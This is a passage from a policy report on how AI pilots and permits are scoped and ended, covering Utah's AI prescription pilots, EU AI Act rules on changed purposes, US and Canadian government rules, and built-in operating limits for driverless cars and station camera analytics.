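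After about three months, Doctronic was still in the first of three phases, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents up to that point. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its doctors as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found ways a hostile user might exploit the system. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had put off measuring most of them until later phases.

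On 20 April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Utah approved more pilots anyway. One lets an AI chatbot from Legion Health renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs, according to DevStyler. In October Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Each company needs its own agreement, so the state must decide openly on each new use, but it can do so before the earlier pilots have produced much evidence.

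Nolla's software may prescribe only topical treatments for adults, from a list of pathways that the company set in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows only the services in Nolla's proposal, and any amendment needs the written consent of all parties. Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the software's outputs cause. The permission ends on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it.

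*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes software that gains independence over three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

The first stage measures how often a doctor agrees with the software. Nolla already reports agreement above 96% in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), so this stage might produce about four disagreements. The stage should catch frequent, obvious errors before they reach anyone. But a doctor who sees the software's recommendation first may tend to accept it. A doctor who works from the same photographs and questionnaire will also miss anything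 missing from them, such as a pregnancy the patient didn't mention.

A hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare harms or differences between groups. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Inflammation can look quite different on darker skin, but the first stage may include only one or two Black patients because fewer than 2% of Utah's residents are Black.

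In the second stage, reviewers see what the software does when no doctor checks its decisions before they reach the patient. They can correct a bad prescription within about a day, perhaps before the patient has used much of the cream. Even so, a serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would have about a 60% chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients.

Both stages may be too short to show whether the treatments work, since acne creams usually need two or three months to work fully. If the pilot advances based on patient numbers alone and the app becomes popular, 500 people could have prescriptions before anyone knows whether the first 100 got better. Setting a minimum length for each stage would fix this with little downside.

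Weekly sampling can reveal a gradual decline in quality, but how soon depends on the sample size. Suppose that 1 prescription in 100 is wrong and a doctor checks 20 a week. The chance of seeing an error in a given week is about 18%, so the first would take five or six weeks to turn up on average. The doctor checks only prescriptions the software has issued, so people it wrongly turned away would not appear in the sample, just as the Paris counts left out the bags the cameras missed.

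If Nolla released a new model after the 500th patient, no doctor would have approved that model's prescriptions one by one. Utah could require Nolla to return to the first stage after any major update, which would mean only another hundred checks for acne creams.

Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot started. The FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot because it considered it outside its remit, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the agency decided Nolla's software was a device that needed review, the company would also have to submit evidence for a stated use to the FDA, and the Utah results would be only part of that evidence.

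## AI laws, trial rules and exemptions for pilots

Utah agrees conditions with one company at a time. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets general rules, but like the FDA's rules, they depend on what the maker says a system is for. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it. Most of the duties it imposes apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

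A railway company might buy video analytics software that the supplier sells for detecting overcrowding, abandoned bags and people in closed parts of stations. A year later, the company might want to use it to catch shoplifters in the station's shops. National law may forbid this, as French law does, but the AI Act's requirements are a separate question.

### When a new purpose makes a system high-risk

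A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definition, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use". A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. That list covers safety systems for road traffic and for water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. It doesn't include railway stations, so the original system is probably not high-risk.

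The company's cheapest plan needs no new software. The product can already flag people who walk the wrong way through a zone, so staff could draw a zone at a shop's entrance and get an alert when someone leaves without passing the tills. The purpose would change from safety to detecting theft, but the system would still only track direction, which nothing on the list clearly covers. The Act therefore doesn't require a new test, although nobody knows how many of these alerts would be correct.

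A second plan adds a model that recognises gestures, such as a hand going into a bag. The list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, and such data can describe how someone moves. An alert that a customer is about to steal seems to infer an intention, but the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude the mere detection of obvious gestures. A supplier could argue that its product detects the gesture and the guard judges the intention. This argument would probably work for software that flags a hand in a bag, and less well for software that scores how suspicious someone looks. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in 2026, and the final version may settle some of these cases.

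Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who receives the alerts. Software that scores people's behaviour for the police probably counts as profiling people to detect crime, which is on the list of high-risk uses. That entry covers only law enforcement authorities and those acting for them, so it doesn't apply when the same scores go to a shop's own guards. For some listed uses, a provider can avoid the high-risk class by showing that its system only prepares a human decision, but not if the system profiles people.

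A third plan compares customers' faces with photographs of known thieves. This is remote biometric identification, which is high-risk whoever uses it.

| Use in the station | High-risk? | Provider, if the railway company makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Crowds, bags, closed areas | Probably not | Supplier |
| People leaving by a shop's entrance | Probably not | Supplier |
| Gestures, alerts to shop guards | Disputed | Railway company, if high-risk |
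| Suspicion scores for the police | Probably | Railway company, if high-risk |
| Faces of known thieves | Yes | Railway company |

The last column follows from a rule in *Article 25* of the amended AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online through its AI Act Service Desk. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The railway company would then have the legal duties of a manufacturer. If it instead bought a finished face recognition product and used it as intended, the supplier would be the provider.

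Under a second rule, anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk becomes its provider, and the system needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count, much as with the FDA's change control plans.

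CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises companies to work out in advance which changes would bring new duties, and says this is harder for general-purpose systems and agents because their purpose is less clear from the start. A provider that states a camera system's purpose as "detecting incidents in public places" gives its customers far more room to change how they use it than one that names station platforms, so a broad description can keep a new use from counting as a change.

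### What the new provider has to redo

As the new provider, the railway company would have to assess the risks of using the system to look for shoplifters, including the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is any use outside the intended purpose that people could be expected to attempt. Catching shoplifters was a foreseeable misuse of the original system, since companies already sell software for it. But the supplier had no duty to plan for it, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems.

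The company would also need test data suited to the place and the people in it, and would have to test against measures and thresholds set beforehand. These are good rules for a change of use, and results from station platforms would hardly meet them.

It would then have to write technical documentation and instructions for use. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and the known circumstances that could reduce it. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the shops ran the system themselves, they would be the deployers, and a shop that lowered the threshold below the range in the instructions would break the law.

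For most listed uses, providers check their own compliance. An outside body must check biometric systems unless the provider has followed official technical standards. Public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act.

The railway company can't do much of this without the supplier's help. Under amendments from 2026, the supplier must provide technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A supplier that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Most suppliers will presumably add that statement to their contracts, which should discourage careful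 companies from reusing the software. A company that reuses it anyway will take on all the duties of a provider without much of the information it needs to meet them.

### Most of these duties start in December 2027

Almost none of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk classification, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. These now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

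The postponed parts of the Act include the rule that makes the railway company a provider and the deployer's duty to follow instructions. If the company starts looking for shoplifters in December 2026, neither will apply to it, though data protection law still will. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules on sandboxes, real-world testing and telling people about certain AI systems have applied since August 2026. Providers and deployers must support their staff in learning about AI, but under the amendments they no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

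Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the new timetable for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only delay those requirements.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. High-risk systems already on the market or in use before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital the European Union added in 2026, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model went on sale. A supplier that lawfully sells one gesture detector in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without an assessment, even to very different shops.

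It isn't clear whether a new purpose would end the exemption. Under the original Act's recitals, a significant change is much the same as a substantial modification, which includes a change of purpose. The 2026 recital mentions only changes to the design. A court might reasonably decide that a system which first becomes high-risk through a new use in 2028 was never exempt. But a company that makes the change before December 2027 has a much stronger claim to the exemption, which gives it an incentive to act before then.

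Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, five months before the French camera permission ends. Systems for private shops have no such deadline.

### Live face recognition by the police

In the shoplifting case, the bans would already stop police from using live face recognition in the station to find shoplifters. Police may use it in public places only to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, or to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list. The list includes organised or armed robbery but not ordinary theft.

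Even for the permitted purposes, police can use the software only if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves each use. In an emergency they can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Permission covers particular people, places and times, which makes function creep difficult. It is a weaker check on accuracy, since a judge can approve a search for a murder suspect without knowing how often the software is wrong in the place where it will be used.

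The ban covers only police and those acting for them. A shop using live recognition for its own purposes would have to comply with data protection law and, from December 2027, with the high-risk rules.

### Temporary routes in the AI Act

The Act provides three ways to use a high-risk system before it has passed the normal assessment. One is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a public authority. When the sandbox period ends, the authority writes a report on the results, which the provider can use in its assessment. Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned.

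Sandboxes also let some public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose. But WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) points out that this processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. A railway company could run old footage through its software to learn how often the software was right. It could not send a guard after someone based on the results, so it would not learn how guards respond.

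Testing in real conditions outside a sandbox is the second route. The Act generally excludes research and testing done before a product goes on sale, but not tests in real conditions, according to the text on ETO AGORA. The provider needs a plan that describes the test's aims, methods, places, people and duration, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. This is close to writing down the evaluated scope before the test starts. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, must approve the plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider can generally assume approval, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains. This is a weakness because an overworked regulator could approve a test without anyone reading the plan.

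According to the text on activeMind.legal, the test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it explains why. People in the test must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Staff must be able to reverse or ignore the system's recommendations. The provider must report the outcome when the test ends.

The consent requirement makes this route almost useless for cameras in a busy station, if passers-by count as people in the test. Police can test without consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people in it, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. Shops have no such exception. They could hire actors to steal things in a closed store, but that wouldn't show how rare real thefts are.

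The third route is for emergencies. RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* limits it to exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of people's life and health, the environment, or important industrial and infrastructural assets. The authority can then allow a system to be used for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46*, police and civil protection services can start using a system before they apply if the case is urgent. If the authority then refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

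This is stricter than the FDA's emergency standard, because the authority may grant the exception only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider may then finish the assessment later. The Act sets no maximum period and requires only that the provider finish "without undue delay", which leaves the authority a lot of discretion.

Until December 2027, a company has little reason to use these routes, because it can put most of these systems into ordinary use without the assessment the routes let it postpone.

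### Pilots in the US government

American federal agencies work under M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to services, even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including searching for faces in public places and detecting weapons for the police.

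For these uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer appeals where appropriate and let users and the public give feedback. An agency that doesn't have the supplier's code or data can still test the system, for instance by giving it examples and checking the results. If a use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop it safely.

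The memo also usefully defines a "significant modification" as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading, including a significant change of context, scope or purpose. Each impact assessment must say how the agency will reassess the system after such a change. But Vought tells agencies to reuse one another's performance assessments and to streamline approval of closely related uses. This saves work if two offices use the same tool to sort the same forms, but not if the uses differ as much as airport gates and street searches.

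Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to decide. The agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so a two-year pilot covering a whole city could arguably qualify.

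An agency can also ask for a waiver, which excuses a high-impact use from one or more of the practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must normally publish a summary. A pilot needs no such finding, annual check or published justification, so an agency with an untested system has good reason to call it a pilot.

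The memo still influenced agencies' work in July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security updated its entries on safeguards. It requires compliance plans every two years until 2036. But it replaced a memo that was only a year old, and a future OMB director could replace it as easily.

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which include some pilots. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB tells agencies to list uses that are in pre-deployment, in a pilot, deployed or retired. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many pilots became permanent, or how long that took. Researchers could make one by following each entry from year to year, provided agencies don't rename or merge entries. This would be much easier if the inventories gave a start date and a planned end date for each pilot. ICE listed Mobile Fortify as deployed, so the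 pilot exemption can't explain its unfinished testing.

### Canada's rule on changed functions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter rules on expert review, human involvement and approval. The department must publish the result and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

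A Canadian department that changes a system's function must revise a public document, even if the new use is no riskier than the old one. Under the EU Act, the railway company could move its system from closed platforms to shop entrances without telling anyone, because neither use is clearly high-risk. The Canadian directive excludes systems in test environments, but a pilot that decides real applications is hard to describe as running in one.

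It is narrower than the EU Act, though, because it covers only federal departments' administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or benefit. Cameras that send a guard to a shop would fall outside it. Compliance also looks patchy. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of those tools don't need an assessment because they don't make administrative decisions, but such a large gap suggests that some departments skipped the step.

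A questionnaire is also weaker evidence than a test, because a department can correctly report that a system's scope has changed without finding out whether the system still works.

### Do pilots need an exemption?

One argument for exempting pilots is that some evidence comes only from real use, such as how often real events happen in a station and whether guards answer the alerts. A rule that required complete evidence before any trial would be circular. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) adds that regulators also learn from trials, and counts sandboxes and real-world testing among the Act's tools for this. Another argument is that a small office that must do months of paperwork before trying a tool on 50 cases may never try it, or may buy the full system relying on the supplier's claims.

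Critics reply that a trial makes a system harder to remove even before the results are known. The French camera software and exam proctoring both remained in use after the events that prompted their introduction, though most of Vancouver's Olympic cameras did not.

The case for gathering evidence is strong, but it doesn't justify the American exemption as written. None of the four conditions requires an agency to answer a question with its pilot, measure errors or report what it found. The exemption also frees pilots from practices that an agency could follow from the first day without field data, such as training operators and letting people appeal. Appeals also produce evidence, because they show which decisions people think are wrong. And an agency that skips the impact assessment may have no plan for reassessing the system when its use changes.

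A better exemption would waive only the requirement to show in advance how well the system works in the field, and would require the pilot to measure this. Utah's acne pilot comes fairly close, since a doctor checks every early prescription while evidence is collected. The EU's testing rules also come close as written, but they require consent, which rules out many of the public places where governments most want to use AI.

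### When a pilot's time runs out

An end date forces a decision only if use has to stop when nobody makes one.

| Arrangement | Time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU test in real conditions | Six months, or a year with an extension | Test must stop |
| EU sandbox | Set in the agreed plan | Test must stop |
| EU emergency exception | Limited period, no maximum | Use must stop on the date the authority set |
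| US waiver | Annual certification | Agency breaks the rules |
| US pilot | "Limited", no figure | Use can continue |
| Canadian system | None | Use can continue |

The EU's test in real conditions has the firmest limit, because the provider can extend the test only once and must complete the normal assessment before the system goes into use. This limit will matter from December 2027, when the assessment becomes compulsory for listed uses. Until then, a provider whose test has run out can usually put the system on the market without the assessment.

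The chief AI officer already has to certify each pilot, so OMB could easily improve the American rule by making that certificate expire after six months. To continue the pilot, an agency would have to publish its results and then either meet the minimum practices or apply for a waiver.

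## Operating limits enforced by the system itself

When a system's permit expires, someone still has to switch the system off. Engineers can also build the limit in, so that the system does not run outside the conditions on its permit. Makers of driverless cars have developed this approach furthest.

### How a driverless car's limits work

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within its ODD, and a level 5 car would have no such limits.

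The international standard ISO 34503 sets out a common way to list the conditions an automated car is designed to operate in. It covers scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). The maker states which values are within the limits and which are outside them.

Testers then try to cover the list. Five road types, four kinds of weather, three light levels and four traffic densities alone make 240 combinations. If 25,000 miles of driving were spread evenly, each combination would get about 104 miles. Real driving is far from even, so a busy junction in fog at night may get none. Makers fill the gaps with simulations and staged tests.

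On the road, the car compares current conditions with its operating limits. Position, speed and time of day are easy to check. Rain and fog are harder, because the car has to infer them from its sensors. A lane closure set up an hour ago may not be on any map, so the car has to recognise the cones.

When a level 3 car is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), it signals the driver to take over. A level 4 car has to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping out of the way of traffic. That manoeuvre can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car that had hit a pedestrian dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

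### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) writes the ODD into its permits. Cruise's September 2021 permit, for example, allowed driverless rides on certain San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour, in weather no worse than light rain and light fog.

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must name the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its vehicles are designed to drive in, and certify that it has designed them to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It must also list conditions the vehicles can't handle reliably and describe how they react to them. Before carrying the public, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations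 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks need ten times as many. The Teamsters union is suing over the rules for trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

A company needs an amended permit before it changes the automation level, the road type, the area, the vehicle model, or the days or hours of operation. It also needs one to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or remove a listed restriction. For cars, each application requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns companies to allow time for this when planning technical changes.

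These are effectively re-evaluation triggers, but a software update isn't one of them. A company can replace the driving software without amending its permit as long as it changes nothing on the list. This is reasonable because updates often fix safety problems and the rules require companies to make them. But after an update, the test miles in the application come from an older version of the software, and the permit has no end date.

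Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. A car that drives 25,000 miles without a crash could still have a true crash rate of about one per 8,000 miles, while American drivers have about one police-recorded crash per 500,000 miles. The required driving can reveal frequent faults, but the evidence for safety has to come mostly from other sources.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled over as its minimal-risk manoeuvre, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It found the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the company had not initially shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company never ran driverless taxis again, and its owner, General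 Motors, stopped funding the business in December 2024.

That crash happened on a permitted street in permitted conditions, so the operational design domain (ODD) could not have prevented it. The relevant limit was the DMV's power to suspend.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has since had a problem with the ODD itself. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November 2026, and that the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The company had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled its software over more than a dozen similar incursions. On 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety",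 and reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

Freeways were on Waymo's list of permitted road types, but its cars couldn't reliably tell when part of a freeway was closed. The DMV responded by removing freeways from the list, a limit the cars can obey because they can tell when they are on one. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average over all its driving and isn't evidence of how safely the cars handle construction zones.

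### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Tesla intended the steering function for highways without cross traffic, but drivers could also engage it on other roads.

In May 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida when his car hit a truck crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Florida in March 2019. Tesla told the board that operational limits don't apply to level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so it couldn't require Tesla to add the safeguards.

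Tesla's position has some logic, since a level 2 driver is responsible at all times and can see that a road has crossings, but it works only if drivers pay attention. J3016 does apply the ODD to level 2, and restricting the system to certain roads was practical. Since 2017 General Motors has sold a level 2 system, Super Cruise, that engages only on roads the company has mapped.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator, closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot with the report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering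 by accident, and in 145, the car left a slippery road, such as a wet one. NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. One fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, involved a truck crossing a highway.

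These figures don't show how many crashes a lock would have prevented, because NHTSA sorted the crashes by how they happened, not by whether the road was suitable for Autopilot. The 145 crashes where grip was poor are the clearest candidates, since Tesla had advised against using Autopilot in those conditions. But a lock would have needed a reliable way to detect a slippery road.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software. Almost 99% of the cars had the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The update added checks and warnings, including for use outside controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and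 notes that drivers had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that part.

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death in a 2019 Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the US and Canada in January 2026. In September it settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, avoiding a jury trial (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

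### Locks, keys, logs and monitors

A location limit, or geofence, compares a system's position with a permitted area. California relies on geofences in requiring companies to direct their self-driving fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Satellite positioning can fail in tunnels, and a fake signal can mislead it. Station cameras stay in place, so their software can reject video from any camera that isn't on a list. This check fails if someone points a listed camera at something else.

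An expiring key is a digitally signed file that the software needs in order to run and that stops working after a set date. It can enforce a sunset clause without anyone visiting the control room. An operator could cheat by setting back the clock on an offline computer, unless the software gets the time from a source it can verify. A more likely failure is that whoever issues the keys renews them without checking anything. A supplier that earns money from every renewal is a poor choice to issue them, so the authority that grants the permit should do it.

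Settings can be locked in much the same way, so that someone outside the control room has to sign off on a new threshold. This stops staff from quietly changing the balance between missed events and false alerts. But the Paris cameras needed several rounds of calibration, and locking the settings on the first day would have preserved the early mistakes. Error rates can also change with the scene even when the threshold stays the same, and staff who can't raise the threshold can still turn down the sound of the alerts.

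Logs don't stop a system from exceeding its limits, but they let someone discover the breach afterwards. If each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, an auditor can usually tell when someone has altered or deleted an entry. These codes don't reveal events the system never recorded. Tesla, for instance, received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only if the car's antenna survived and had a signal. NHTSA calculated that airbags go off in 18% of the crashes that police report, so a company that counted crashes only from such data would miss most of them.

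The most ambitious tool is a monitor that scores how much each image differs from the training images, and warns someone or stops the system when the score passes a threshold. In principle, it can catch unfamiliar conditions that nobody thought to list.

Such monitors work best on obvious changes, where they are least needed. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, tests them on image classifiers. In its 2023 results, one of the best methods had an AUC of about 0.96 on images very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures. Its AUC fell to about 0.78 on new objects that resembled familiar ones, which means that, given one familiar image and one new one, it would rate the familiar image as stranger more than one time in five. A station monitor would probably notice a camera covered in paint but might well miss a change in how passengers dress.

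Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has a narrower monitor that is meant to warn the driver when glare, dust or fog degrades the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, that now covers about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla began an update in June 2024, and its own analysis found that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

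The monitor's failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody counted the times when it warned a driver early enough. But the crashes do show that a monitor can fail in ordinary conditions its designers had expected, such as glare.

### Why purpose is harder to enforce

A computer can check the date, a camera's identity and a program's version, but not why a guard wants to know that someone is in a closed passage. That purpose depends on what people do after the software has sent the alert.

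Designers can indirectly restrict what a system is used for by leaving out detectors that the permitted use doesn't need, sending alerts only to certain staff, and deleting images quickly. These measures make a new use less convenient, but they don't stop control room staff from radioing an alert to the police, much as the health office in Mainz passed on Luca's contact data.

An auditor can compare a system's alerts with what staff did about them. If a safety system's alerts mostly lead to fines, its purpose has changed, even if the permit still describes it as a safety system. This check depends on honest records and on someone reading them, so it will catch a routine new use more easily than an occasional one.

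### An illustrative permit

The permit below, including its figures, was invented for this report as an example. It is for video analytics in a railway station where maintenance vehicles use one of the passages at night, when that passage is closed to the public.

| Term | Condition | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Detection model 4.2 | Software loads only the model with the approved digital fingerprint |
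| Cameras | 12 listed cameras, each with a reference picture | Software rejects other video and pauses a camera whose view has changed |
| Event types | Overcrowding on two platforms, people in the closed passage | Supplier leaves out other detectors |
| Thresholds | 4 people per square metre, passage score of 70 | Changes need the authority's signature |
| Hours | Platforms 6 am to 10 pm, passage 11 pm to 5 am | Clock that staff can't reset |
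| Purpose | Preventing crushes and accidents with vehicles | Alerts only to the safety team, monthly audit of what staff did |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027 | Key held by the authority |
| Re-evaluation triggers | New model, changed camera view, new event type, new purpose, alerts at double or half the tested rate for two weeks, or precision below 50% in a monthly check | Use stops on affected cameras until a new test |

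Suppose technicians turn one of the passage cameras by 30 degrees to see past a new sign. The picture no longer matches the reference, so the software pauses that camera while the other 11 continue. The operator redraws the detection zone and sends colleagues through the passage 20 times. If the software detects them 18 times, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. That may be enough for a passage with slow vehicles and a second camera. The authority then signs a new reference picture. The whole job might take one evening. If it took weeks, operators would look for ways round it. The software will sometimes pause a camera wrongly, perhaps because of a parked trolley, so the operator needs a quick way to report that.

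Suppose the supplier releases a software update, version 4.3, that closes a security hole and also contains a new detection model. The new model's fingerprint doesn't match, so the model won't load. The permit covers only the detection model, so the supplier can send the security fix separately rather than leave the hole open for months.

Before approving the new model, the authority runs both versions on 500 labelled clips from the station's own cameras. The new model has to find at least as many events as the old one, with no more false alerts. Like the FDA's change control plans, this sets the pass mark in advance. The authority should replace some of the clips for each test and keep the whole set from the supplier, which could otherwise tune its models to the test.

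The new purpose is the hardest of the three changes for the system to detect. In winter people begin to sleep in the closed passage, and the station manager decides to use the alerts to fine them. The version, cameras, thresholds and hours all stay the same, so every automatic check passes. If the safety team passes on the alerts by phone, the software can't detect that either. The monthly audit might detect it, but only if staff record the fines.

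The permit then requires a new evaluation, but the software could easily pass it, because someone really is in the passage each time. The manager would still need permission to use a safety system to punish people for sleeping there, and the authority would have to decide openly whether to give it.

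## Licence terms and evaluation reports for general-purpose models

The supplier of the station software could limit its uses by leaving out most of the detectors. Companies that sell general-purpose models, such as the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, can't do the same, because customers buy one model to translate letters, write software and answer complaints, and then find other uses for it. Under EU law, most systems are assessed for the purpose their makers state, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test.

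Suppose a railway company successfully tests such a model as a chat assistant for passengers. A year later, the company connects it to the booking system so it can cancel tickets and pay refunds. The model is now an agent, meaning it acts through tools (programs it can call to look up or change something). It may pay a wrong refund before anyone has checked it, whereas a passenger could ignore a wrong answer in the chat.

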